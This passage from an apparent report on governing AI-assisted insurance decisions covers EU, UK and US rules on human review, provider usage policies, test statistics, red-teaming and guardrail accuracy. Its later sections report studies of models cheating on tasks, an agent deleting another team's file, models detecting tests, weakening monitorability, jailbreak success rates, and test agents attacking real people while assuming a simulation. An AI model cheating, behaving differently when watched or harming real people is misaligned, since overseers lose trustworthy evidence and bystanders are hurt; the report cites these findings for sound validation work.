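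The Commission's examples also include two tools for case handlers. A chatbot that answers legal questions about one applicant's eligibility for public care is high-risk, because its answers influence the decision. A tool that only summarises medical reports can be exempt from the high-risk duties if the case handler must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. This condition is easily broken, because organisations usually buy summarisers so that staff don't have to read the reports.

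These classifications could change. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* describes the guidelines of 19 May 2026 as a draft with no timetable for adoption, and even the final version won't bind the courts.

#### The new dates

The duties for listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved them to 2 December 2027, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. For high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, the duties apply from 2 August 2028.

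Systems already in use before the relevant date are exempt from the duties unless their design later changes significantly. A lender could put a credit-scoring system into use in November 2027 and run it for years without meeting them. Because providers replace their language models so often, how long such exemptions last will depend largely on whether a new version of the underlying model counts as a significant design change. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

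All deployers, including the private insurer, must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. The same regulation weakened this duty, which previously required them to ensure a sufficient level of literacy.

### American rules for agencies and health insurers

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22, so the rules depend on who is deciding. For federal agencies, the main text is memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued on 3 April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. As in the EU's draft guidelines, a system can count as high-impact even if a person oversees it.

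Agencies must test a high-impact system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, provide suitable human oversight and offer affected people a way to appeal. They had a year to put these practices in place, and must stop using any high-impact system that doesn't comply. The memorandum doesn't bind private companies, although agencies can pass its requirements on to their contractors. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing, for example if it would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. States can set rules aside too, as Utah did for its AI prescribing pilots.

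California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since 1 January 2025, comes closest to the insurer's case. It applies to state-regulated health plans and health insurers, and to contractors that review treatment requests for them. It doesn't cover employers' self-funded plans, which federal law largely exempts from state insurance rules.

Under SB 1120, software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, can decide whether care is medically necessary. They must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. An insurer therefore couldn't let its model cut a request for twelve physiotherapy sessions to six, even if the insurer called the result a partial approval.

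The law allows insurers to use AI elsewhere in the process. A model can approve a request or sort the files for the clinicians. It can probably also refuse someone whose policy has lapsed, because that refusal doesn't depend on medical necessity. Any tool the insurer uses must consider the individual patient's clinical data, not only group statistics. The insurer must also review the tool's performance periodically and let the state inspect the tool.

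California's SB 1120 is unusually specific about the reviewer. It requires a licence, where the EU texts require competence, and lists what the reviewer must consider. But it sets no minimum time per file, so a licensed physician could still approve a model's refusals in bulk. A regulator would have to check reviewers' workloads to detect this.

### Banks and the gap left by SR 26-2

On 17 April 2026, three American bank regulators, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance on dealing with faulty models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It recommends validating a model before its first use, comparing its outputs with real outcomes, and monitoring it afterwards. It also recommends "effective challenge",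 which means criticism from independent experts with enough standing to force changes.

A footnote excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". A language model that reads loan applicants' bank statements and recommends a refusal is therefore not covered, although a conventional statistical model that scores the applicants is. The OCC has observed that banks "may consider expanding their use" of these excluded systems for material financial decisions, according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026).

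SR 26-2 creates no enforceable standards, even for the models it covers, and examiners won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. For tools outside the guidance's scope, a bank's own risk management and governance practices should determine the controls. Examiners can still act on violations of law, and on unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. Consumer law applies whatever technology a bank uses. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender may not discriminate on grounds such as race or sex, and an applicant it turns down has a right to the specific principal reasons. A bank can't meet that requirement with reasons that a language model has invented.

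The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that, before going further, the regulators planned to ask the industry "in the near future" for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents. In June 2026, The Financial Express's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported that examiners were questioning banks about AI, and the formal request was still only a plan. The OCC's later framework for examiners, described above, doesn't bind banks either.

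The UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how financial firms treat customers, also expects firms to use existing frameworks and doesn't plan AI-specific rules, according to Ropes & Gray. But it wants firms to be able to show how their AI governance works in practice.

### Financial regulators' doubts about the person in the loop

In *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, Alexander (2026) reported in May that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulation, considered checking individual outputs inadequate. They thought it was more important for people to take responsibility for the whole process.

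Industry participants had raised the problem with the Bank of England three months earlier, in February. *BoE told 'human-in-the-loop' model is breaking down as AI scales* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that they said generative and agentic systems were straining traditional validation and control as they moved into core processes. Firms have an interest in making that argument because review costs them money, so it carries more weight when supervisors, who don't bear the cost, reach a similar view.

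These are officials' opinions and don't change anyone's legal duties. They also suit trading or fraud screening better than refusals of care. A bank can compensate a customer after it finds a faulty process, but making a manager responsible for the process doesn't help a patient whose file nobody read. The insurer could follow the officials' advice by making one executive answerable for the error rate, and still have a clinician examine each refusal.

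### What the model providers allow

A deployer also has to follow its provider's usage policy, which works as part of their contract. The provider can suspend a customer who breaks the policy, but a patient usually cannot enforce it. The policies of the three large American providers use similar language but differ in their practical effects.

OpenAI's policy effective 29 October 2025 prohibits automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas "without human review". These areas include insurance, medicine, credit, employment, housing, education and essential government services. The policy doesn't specify who should review the decisions or how closely.

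Anthropic's policy of 15 September 2025 lists health insurance claims and coverage decisions among its high-risk uses. An organisation using Anthropic's models for these decisions must have a qualified professional in the field review the output before it becomes final, and must disclose its use of AI. These requirements apply only to consumer-facing uses, and dealings between businesses are exempt. A coverage decision sent to a patient looks consumer-facing, but an insurer might argue that a recommendation seen only by its staff is not.

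Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy of 17 December 2024 forbids automated decisions "without human supervision" if they have a material detrimental effect on individual rights in high-risk domains, including insurance and healthcare. "Supervision" is a looser word than "review" and could describe someone watching a dashboard while refusals take effect. Google restricts only detrimental decisions, so the insurer could let a Google model approve requests alone. OpenAI's policy isn't limited to detrimental decisions, so an automatic approval might break it if the approval counts as a high-stakes decision.

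Providers revise these policies, sometimes more than once a year, so the insurer should record which version it relied on when it chose the use case. It should also check the current version whenever it renews the contract or changes models.

### The rules applied to the insurer's refusals

| Rule | Whom it binds | Decisions it covers | Human involvement that counts | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
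| GDPR Article 22 | Organisations that control personal data | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Someone with the authority and competence to change the result, who considers the data | 25 May 2018 |
| UK Articles 22A–22D | The same, under UK law | The same, with stricter limits for sensitive data | "Meaningful" involvement in the decision | February 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Uses listed in Annex III | Trained, competent people with authority to override and stop the system | 2 December 2027 |
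| M-25-21 | US federal agencies | High-impact AI affecting rights or safety | Oversight suited to the use, plus appeals | Issued 3 April 2025, with a year to comply |
| California SB 1120 | State-regulated health plans, health insurers and their contractors | Denial, delay or change of care on grounds of medical necessity | A licensed, competent clinician decides | 1 January 2025 |
| SR 26-2 | No one (guidance, mainly for US banks above $30 billion) | Conventional models; generative AI is out of scope | Independent expert challenge to the model, with no case-by-case review | 17 April 2026 |
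| OpenAI usage policy | Customers | High-stakes decisions in sensitive areas | Human review | Version of 29 October 2025 |
| Anthropic usage policy | Customers | Consumer-facing high-risk uses, including coverage decisions | Prior review by a qualified professional | Version of 15 September 2025 |
| Google usage policy | Customers | Detrimental decisions in high-risk domains | Human supervision | Version of 17 December 2024 |

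If the insurer is a private company in the EU, the AI Act's high-risk duties probably don't apply to its 2,000 monthly refusals. Article 22 of the GDPR does, because a refusal affects a patient's legal entitlement under the policy and the model uses health data. The insurer could ask patients for explicit consent, but consent must be freely given, and a patient who needs an operation paid for can't easily say no. It would be safer to have a reviewer decide each refusal.

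In some countries, approvals are easier to automate than refusals. Germany's Federal Data Protection Act allows fully automated decisions under an insurance contract when the insurer grants the request, and lets insurers use health data for those decisions. Insurers can also automate some refusals that follow binding fee rules for treatment, as long as the patient can have a person intervene and can contest the result.

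SB 1120 would allow the same arrangement in California. The model could approve 8,000 requests, and licensed clinicians would decide the other 2,000 wherever medical necessity was in question. That would take a little over three full-time clinicians. The insurer would still have to check its model provider's policy before issuing the approvals without human review.

California's SB 1120 limits an insurer's ability to give a model full authority over even a narrow range of decisions, such as requests for replacement hearing-aid batteries. The law has no exception for small items, so a clinician would have to make any decision to refuse a battery as medically unnecessary. The insurer could let the model approve batteries and turn away people whose cover had lapsed, but would have to send the remaining requests to a person.

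## Safety evaluation and red-teaming before release

None of these laws and policies specifies how accurate the insurer's model must be before it goes live. The insurer has to set that standard itself and design tests to show whether the model meets it.

### The validation procedure

1. The insurer lists the harms that errors could cause. NIST's twelve risks are a useful prompt, but the list should name particular failures. The model might refuse a valid request, leave an allergy out of a summary, cite a policy clause that doesn't exist or put one patient's records into another's file.
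2. It writes a pass mark for each harm before testing. The limit might be 3% for wrong answers overall and far lower for refusals of urgent treatment.
3. It builds test cases from the real task. A random sample of past requests will include the illegible scans that staff might leave out if they chose the files by hand. Rare but dangerous requests need adding separately, because a random sample may contain none. Staff also have to delete the old decision from each file, or the model could copy the answer.
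4. It tests the whole system, including the instructions given to the model, the software that looks up policy clauses and any filters. If developers add a filter later, the insurer has to test again.
5. It runs each case several times.
6. It compares error rates between groups of patients.
7. Domain experts grade the results. Two claims reviewers decide each case separately, without seeing the model's answer, and a senior clinician settles any disagreement. If the reviewers disagree often, the policy is probably unclear, and the insurer can't fairly mark a model against it.
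8. The developers fix the faults, and the insurer retests with cases they haven't seen. Otherwise the fix may work only on the files that revealed the problem.
9. A named executive accepts the remaining risk in writing. The record gives the version tested, the results, the known failures and the reasons for releasing the system anyway.

### Pass marks and sample sizes

If the insurer will tolerate 300 errors a month, its limit is 3% of requests. A system with a true error rate of exactly 3% would average 30 errors in a test of 1,000 random requests, but it could easily make 22 or 38 by chance. The insurer should therefore pass the system only if it makes 20 errors or fewer, because a system at the limit would make so few less than one time in twenty. The model with the 4% error rate would make about 40 errors and fail.

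This sample would contain too few wrongful refusals to compare hospitals, treatments or groups of patients. The model would refuse about 200 of the 1,000 requests, and if refusals and approvals are equally likely to be wrong, only eight of those refusals would be errors. The insurer could take a second sample of 1,000 from the model's refusals alone, which would contain about 40 errors. Grading that sample would take 500 hours if two reviewers each spent 15 minutes on every file.

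### The rule of three

For the worst failures, such as refusing urgent cancer treatment, the insurer will want to see none in testing. But a clean test doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 300 tests, that chance is 5% when p is about 1%, and lower when p is higher, so a clean result puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 1%.

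The rule of three gives a quick estimate of this bound:

95% upper bound after n clean tests ≈ 3 / n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

Even after 300 clean tests, the insurer can't rule out a 1% failure rate, which would mean 100 serious failures a month. One failure in 300 tests would raise the upper bound to about 1.6%. Lowering the bound to 0.1%, or ten failures a month, takes about 3,000 clean tests. One reviewer spending 15 minutes on each file would need 750 hours to grade them.

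The tests have to be independent, so running 30 files ten times each doesn't count as 300 tests. If the model treats a file the same way every time, the insurer has tested only 30 cases, and the bound is about 10%. The cases must also resemble live requests, because the insurer would learn little about the failure rate on faxes from testing 3,000 neatly typed files.

Repeated attempts also make it more likely that a system will pass by chance. A system with a true failure rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing 300 tests without a failure. If the developers submit ten versions, all with this same failure rate, there is a 40% chance that at least one will pass. The insurer should record every attempt, pass or fail, and ask for a longer run without failures after each failed attempt.

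### Differences between groups

An acceptable average can hide a high error rate in one group. Suppose a model handles 10,000 requests a month, and 1,000 of them include patient records translated from another language. The model gets 150 of these wrong, along with 250 of the other 9,000. The overall error rate is 4%, but it is 15% for patients with translated records and under 3% for everyone else.

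Alsayed (2026), in *Operational AI Deployment Assurance*, argues that good overall results are not enough to justify release, and that different measures of fairness can lead to conflicting conclusions about the same system. His tests used face recognition, but an example from insurance shows the same conflict.

Suppose two groups of patients each send 1,000 requests, of which 900 are valid in group A and 600 in group B. The model refuses every invalid request and wrongly refuses 5% of the valid ones in both groups, or 45 in group A and 30 in group B. It treats the groups equally by that measure, but 31% of the refusals in group A are wrong (45 of 145), compared with 7% in group B (30 of 430). A refused patient in group A therefore has far more reason to appeal.

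The model can't equalise both measures here unless it stops making wrongful refusals or starts approving invalid requests. The insurer has to choose between them, and should do so before testing, because afterwards it could pick whichever makes the model look fair. The share of valid requests refused seems the better choice, since it is the risk that a patient entitled to treatment faces.

Alsayed also complains that many organisations measure such differences but do nothing more than report them. He proposes readiness classes, so that a poor result would restrict or block release. The idea is sensible, but his framework is still mostly conceptual, and he hasn't shown that it improves decisions about language models.

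### Using a second model as a grader

A computer can check a decision to "approve" or "refuse" against the experts' answer. Summaries and refusal letters are harder to mark because a correct one can take many forms, and having people read thousands of them is expensive. Organisations therefore often use a second model as a grader. It receives the source file, the output and written criteria, and returns a mark.

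*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) used this method in a Google benchmark of 544 questions meant to be easy for people. A Gemini model compared each answer with a reference answer or a list of criteria and returned "yes" or "no". A Claude model then re-examined the failed answers and flagged only 3% of them as possibly correct. Because this check covered only failed answers, it couldn't find bad answers that the grader had passed, which are the more dangerous mistakes in a safety test.

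The researchers also had two models classify the cause of each failure. The models agreed 84% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But two models can make the same mistakes, and although the researchers spot-checked the labels, they didn't have human annotators validate them.

The insurer should compare its grader with human labels, but simple agreement is a poor measure of how well the grader works. Suppose a model writes 1,000 summaries, and experts find serious errors in 40. The grader flags 36 of those, along with 19 of the 960 good summaries. It agrees with the experts on 97.7% of the summaries, but a grader that passed every summary, and so caught no errors, would agree with them on 96%.

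Two separate rates are more informative: s, the share of bad outputs that the grader flags (here 90%), and f, the share of good outputs that it wrongly flags (here 2%). The insurer can also use them to correct the grader's total:

true error rate ≈ (share flagged − f) / (s − f)

The grader flagged 55 of the 1,000 summaries, or 5.5%. The corrected rate is (5.5% − 2%) / (90% − 2%), or about 4%, which matches the experts' count.

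A random 100 summaries would contain only about four bad ones, so to estimate s the insurer needs a larger collection of summaries that experts know to be wrong. Real errors are better than invented ones, which tend to be more obvious. The experts should label the summaries before they see the grader's marks, since automation bias could otherwise make the grader look more accurate than it is. The insurer has to repeat the comparison whenever it changes the grading model.

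Test cases need human checks too. Kelly and colleagues began with 315 groups of related questions. They dropped 64 because fewer than three out of four people could solve the original question, and another 115 after an audit for problems such as ambiguous wording and wrong reference answers. An insurer that turned old files into test cases without a similar audit could penalise the model for mistakes the insurer's own reviewers had made.

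### Single-try accuracy and consistency

*Humanity's First Exam* also shows how much a single run can miss. It tests 18 models on four closely related versions of each question, running every version six times. It calculates single-try accuracy and a much stricter score, the chance that a model answers all four versions correctly on four tries each, where one mistake in the 16 answers counts as a failure.

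The five best models got 96% to 98% of single tries right but averaged 85.8% on the strict score. Small gaps between models also widened. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single tries and by 29.4 points on the strict score.

Some of this drop comes from multiplying probabilities. If a model got each answer right 97.8% of the time and its mistakes fell at random, it would have about a 70% chance of getting 16 right in a row. GPT-6.2 Astra had that single-try accuracy but scored 92.4% on the strict measure, because its mistakes were concentrated in a few questions that it got wrong almost every time. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on all six tries, and half from questions on which its answers varied.

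The insurer needs different remedies for inconsistent and consistent errors. It can catch inconsistent answers by running each request three times and sending any disagreement to a reviewer. If the model misreads a clause the same way every time, the three answers will match, so the insurer can find the error only by comparing them with an expert's answer.

Single-try accuracy is still the right measure for predicting the number of errors if the insurer runs each live request only once. The strict score is more useful for judging whether two patients with the same condition would get the same answer when their doctors word the requests differently.

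The percentages don't carry over to insurance. The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed, which makes failure look more common than it would be in routine work. The people who tried the original questions in the final set got 90.8% of them right, so "easy for people" doesn't mean that people always answer correctly.

The type of failure may carry over better. Errors in reading images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving a model more time to reason helped much less with images than with text. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its strict score on mathematical and rule-following questions from 55.1% to 97.5%, but its score on visual questions only from 66.8% to 69.9%. The insurer should therefore report results for scanned forms and charts separately from those for typed text.

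### What counts as red-teaming

By the 1960s, the US military was using "red team" for a group that modelled how the Soviet Union would behave. Computer security specialists later adopted the term for people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) describes how the term spread to AI companies, regulators and public testing.

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined 104 research papers and six red-teaming exercises on systems including GPT-4 and Bing Chat. It found no agreed definition of red-teaming. Some teams investigated one danger, such as risks to national security, while others looked for anything "harmful". All six exercises found problems that more systematic tests seemed to have missed, but none led the developer to withhold the model. Only three resulted in published examples of the problems.

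Feffer and colleagues conclude that offering red-teaming as the answer to every risk verges on "security theater", protection that is mostly for show. The models in their six cases are now several generations old, and companies may have done more than they disclosed. But the criticism still applies to any provider that says it has red-teamed a model but gives no details.

The research may also barely address a deployer's main risk. Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with content whose harm people disagree about, such as hate speech, and another 19 only with outputs almost everyone would reject, such as leaked private data. A polite, well-written letter that wrongly refuses a patient an operation could pass both kinds of test.

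Feffer and colleagues list questions for planning a red-teaming exercise, and the insurer can ask its model provider the same questions. Which version did the team test, and with which safeguards? What failures were the testers looking for? Who took part, and how much time and access did they have? Who is responsible for the fixes, and how will anyone know whether they worked?

### Who should do the red-teaming

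NIST describes four types of team.

| Type | Who takes part | Possible use at the insurer | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General public | People without special expertise | Patients and doctors' office staff write requests in their own words | They tend to find the easiest failures |
| Expert | Specialists in medicine, security or another relevant field | Surgeons write valid requests that look as if they fall outside the policy | Few people, high cost and shared assumptions |
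| Combination | Members of the public and experts | Clinicians check and sharpen the cases that patients wrote | Experts still have to read every case |
| Human and AI | People working with a model | A model turns one clinician's difficult file into thousands of variations | The variations may all test the same weakness |

A team's time and incentives also affect what it finds. In the exercises Feffer and colleagues studied, crowdworkers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while two other exercises lasted six or seven months. Some crowdworkers kept returning to one type of harm because it was easy to produce. If the insurer paid its testers for each failure, it might receive many versions of the same one, so it should pay more for new kinds of failure.

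In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Bullwinkel and colleagues drew eight lessons from tests by Microsoft's red team. They advise starting from what the system can do and where people will use it, which matches the first step of the validation procedure above. They recommend combining automation with human testers, because automation helps a team cover more ground but people are still essential for judging harms that depend on expertise, culture or emotion. They also found that simple attacks often work, so a deployer shouldn't assume that only a sophisticated attacker could cause a failure.

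A larger comparison favours automation, at least for problems with a clear solution. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025), Mulla and colleagues analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people to solve 30 security challenges involving language models. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%, although only about 5% of participants used automation. Manual approaches were sometimes faster on challenges that required creative reasoning.

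The participants chose their own methods, so those who automated may simply have been more skilled. The challenges also had definite solutions that software could recognize, but software has no similar way to check whether a refusal is medically wrong. At the insurer, automation would be good at generating variations on test cases and checking whether a cited clause exists, but clinicians would still have to write the first difficult cases and judge the answers.

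Expert teams still find ways past the safeguards of the strongest models. A UK government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes tests by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines advanced models. Its red-teamers needed several hours to find a general way around one model's safety rules, compared with minutes for the previous generation, but every system they tested was vulnerable. An exercise that ended after an hour might have found nothing in the newer model, so a clean result means little unless the team reports how long it tried.

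### Why red-teaming can't estimate failure rates

Red-teamers choose inputs they expect to cause failures, so their success rate doesn't predict how often the system will fail in ordinary use. If a clinician writes 50 difficult files to test an insurer's model and the model gets 20 wrong, the insurer has 20 failures to investigate, but it can't assume a 40% error rate in live use. Even if the model fails just as often on similar live requests, the exercise doesn't show how common those requests are.

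Red-teaming results depend on how much effort testers make, as a public contest in November 2026 shows. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by an AI security company, reports that 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to get around the safeguards of various models. They succeeded in 2.8% of attempts, but about three-quarters of participants never succeeded. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.3% for the most resistant model to 11.4% for the least resistant.

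Even a 0.3% success rate per attempt gives little protection against a persistent attacker. If every attempt has the same chance of success, someone who tries 1,000 times has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The contest results are useful for comparing models under attack, but a doctor who submits one honest request isn't attacking the model, so the insurer can't multiply those results by 10,000 requests to get a monthly total.

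Safety evaluation and red-teaming work best together. When red-teamers find that the model mishandles requests involving two overlapping policies, the insurer can search its past files to see how common those requests are. It can then add a random sample of those requests to the safety evaluation and measure the model's error rate on them. NIST suggests field tests with large groups of users to estimate how likely a harm is in real conditions.

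### Passing without doing the task

A test score can also mislead if the model passes without doing the work. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and had each of 1,518 records of their work audited. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% legitimately. In 37.1% of the passes, the model had cheated, for example by looking up a published solution.

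Under the strictest instructions not to cheat, the models' rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. For four models, a stricter prompt increased cheating. These models were agents with tools and internet access, so they had more opportunities to cheat than a model that only reads a file. Still, the insurer should have someone read a sample of the records behind correct answers as well as wrong ones, because a model could get the right answer from a reviewer's old note that someone forgot to delete.

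Cheating rates differ widely between models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a Gray Swan test that measured how often 20 models cheated when acting as agents on ordinary tasks. The test used 25 scenarios across 11 settings and ran each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was still using. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

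Cheating rates also differ widely between models from the same company. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6% of runs, while Gemini 4 Neon, released six days later, cheated in 8.0%. A provider's reputation is therefore a poor substitute for results on the exact model the insurer plans to use.

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes the view that such behaviour is a warning about higher-stakes settings. Caution is reasonable, though the scenarios don't measure how often a model would cheat on insurance requests. The risk would be greatest if the insurer gave an agent a target, such as closing every file within two days, and let it mark missing records as received.

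### Models that suspect a test

Validation relies on the system behaving in live use as it did in testing. That is less certain if the model can distinguish testing from live use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in the institute's pre-release tests, several properties that help monitors catch a misbehaving system are weakening. Those monitors typically review an agent's actions and the reasoning text it writes as it plans. If that text becomes less revealing, testers may also find it harder to notice when a model has identified a task as a possible test.

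Even a model that suspects a test may not behave any differently. In Anthropic's audit of its Claude Mythos 5.2 model, investigators used tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that the judge found this in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. Without that estimate, an outsider can't tell how far to discount a good result.

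These findings come from tests that give models a chance to misbehave. A routine treatment request offers fewer clues that it is a test, especially if the insurer uses real files and sends them through the same software as live ones. The insurer can also run 500 files twice, once with a sentence saying that this is a test and once without. If the refusals differ by more than they do between ordinary repeat runs, the test results are a poor guide to live use. If they don't, the result is only partly reassuring, because the model may have treated both runs as tests.

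A model can also be wrong about being in a simulation. In August 2026, AISI disclosed that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

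AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests after the incident. It resumed most testing only after restricting internet access, adding live monitoring and reassessing how it designs its tests, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). An insurer's tests are far less dangerous, but an agent that can send letters or stop payments should still be tested on copies of the mailing and payment systems, so that a refusal issued during a test never reaches a patient.

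Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. For the insurer, a serious failure should therefore count against the pass mark even if the developers argue that the model recognised the file as a test.

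## Measured performance of guardrails

The insurer's model makes 400 errors a month, 100 more than the insurer will tolerate. The insurer can't fix its provider's model, but it can add checks that stop some wrong answers before they reach patients. Published results for such checks vary widely, and a product that does well in one test can be useless in another.

### Between the request and its effect

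| Guardrail | Position | What it can stop at the insurer | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | Before the model reads the request | Off-topic or garbled messages | A normal-looking request with a page missing |
| Limit on tools and permissions | While the model works, and before any action | Opening another patient's file, sending a letter | Mistakes in whatever the model may still do |
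| Fixed output format | As the model answers | An answer with no clear decision or clause number | A wrong decision in the right format |
| Output classifier | After the model answers | Abusive or dangerous text | A polite letter with the wrong decision |
| Check against source documents | After the model answers | A clause or test result that isn't in the files | A real clause that doesn't apply to the patient |
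| Hard-coded rule | Before the answer takes effect | Any automatic refusal of cancer treatment | Situations nobody wrote a rule for |
| Escalation rule | Before the answer takes effect | Answers with missing records or low confidence | Errors that the model states with confidence |

The survey *Safeguarding large language models* describes guardrails as rule-based, but many are now language models, so they make errors too. In decisions about people, some of the most important guardrails operate after the model produces its output and before any action is taken.

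*Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* describes a trial that checked both participants' messages and the AI's replies. A fine-tuned model sorted the messages into on-topic and off-topic, and the program steered people back to the conversation when they strayed. Other checks reviewed the replies before participants saw them.

Some guardrails mainly make other guardrails possible. If the insurer's model has to return "approve", "refuse" or "escalate" with a clause number, software can look up the clause, which it couldn't do if the model only mentioned "the usual policy terms".

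### Catch rate, false-alarm rate and precision

A guardrail's catch rate, or recall, is the share of wrong outputs that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that it flags. Its precision is the share of its flags that fall on wrong outputs.

Suppose the insurer's check has a catch rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. It flags 360 of the 400 wrong outputs, missing 40, and also flags 480 of the 9,600 right ones. Only 360 of the 840 flags are correct, so precision is 43%, even though the catch rate and false-alarm rate both look good.

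With e for the model's error rate, c for the catch rate and f for the false-alarm rate:

precision = ce / (ce + f(1 − e))

Precision falls as errors become rarer. If the model improved to only 100 errors a month, the same check would raise 90 correct flags and 495 false ones, and precision would drop to 15%.

*HalluPeer* (2026) shows the same effect in real documents. It tested detectors of made-up claims on 1,161 scientific peer reviews, of which only 20 contained any. One detector found all 20 but flagged 272 reviews, so about 93% of its flags were false. Claude Opus 4.7 found 17 and wrongly flagged only 0.3% of the other reviews. A journal that has time to read 272 reviews might still prefer the first detector, because it missed none of the 20.

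Even a check with 43% precision could save the insurer time, since reading the 840 flagged files takes 210 hours, compared with 2,500 for all 10,000. If reviewers correct 60% of the errors they see and overturn 1% of the right answers, reading only the flagged files would leave 189 errors, compared with 256 if they read every file. Reviewers may behave differently when they know that software has flagged a file, which experiments could test.

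### Filters tested in other fields and languages

The best-documented guardrails are filters for dangerous content. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) compared three of them on high-risk medical questions. Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma both blocked more than 98% of the harmful questions, but Llama Guard also blocked 64 harmless clinical ones. OpenAI's moderation tool blocked only 46% of the harmful questions, with almost no false alarms.

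Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *BabelSafe*, tested 11 existing guardrails in 13 language settings, including Arabic, Japanese and Canadian French. They took safety rules from 17 regulatory documents and wrote the test cases directly in each language. Some cases were simple requests, some placed the same subject in a realistic professional setting, and others were model answers close to the line between safe and unsafe.

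| Test | Guardrail | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk medical questions | Llama Guard 3 (1B) | Over 98% | 6.4% |
| High-risk medical questions | ShieldGemma (2B) | Over 98% | 1.3% |
| High-risk medical questions | OpenAI moderation | 46% | Near zero |
| Regulatory rules, simple requests | Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 46% | 46% |
| Regulatory rules, simple requests | OpenAI moderation | 1% | 0% |
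| Regulatory rules, simple requests | gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 94% | 27% |
| Regulatory rules, professional setting | gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 72% | 0% |
| Regulatory rules, model answers | gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 44% | 0% |

The version of Llama Guard that did well on medical questions flagged harmless requests as often as harmful ones when tested on the regulatory rules. This is partly because the rules cover subjects its developers did not have in mind, such as obligations on companies that develop AI. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard also had an advantage over most of the other guardrails because it received the relevant rule with each request. A deployer with its own policy should therefore prefer a guardrail that accepts that policy as input.

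Zhao and colleagues also built a guardrail, which caught 99% of the simple requests and 97% of those in a professional setting. But they had trained it on data from the same source as the test, and it still missed about half of the unsafe answers. Five language models supplied the labels treated as correct, and human annotators agreed with those labels 81.6% of the time.

Guardrails can catch as much harmful text in other languages as in English. *SITO* (2026) tested a commercial text-safety service on English, Ukrainian and Surzhyk, a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian. The service caught 88.6% of harmful English texts and at least that share in every Ukrainian and mixed-language group. Its false-alarm rate was 1.3% in English and 4.3% in Ukrainian, although the margins of error overlapped. False alarms were more common in *Bielik Guard* (2026), where multilingual filters wrongly flagged 16–17%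 of prompts from Polish speakers.

Specialised rules are also difficult for guardrails to apply. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested guardrails on finance-sector policies using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only when precision and catch rate are both high. On one of those policies, average scores ranged from 0.287 for the first Llama Guard to 0.684 for Amazon's Bedrock guardrail.

Determined attackers lower the protection that such tests measure.

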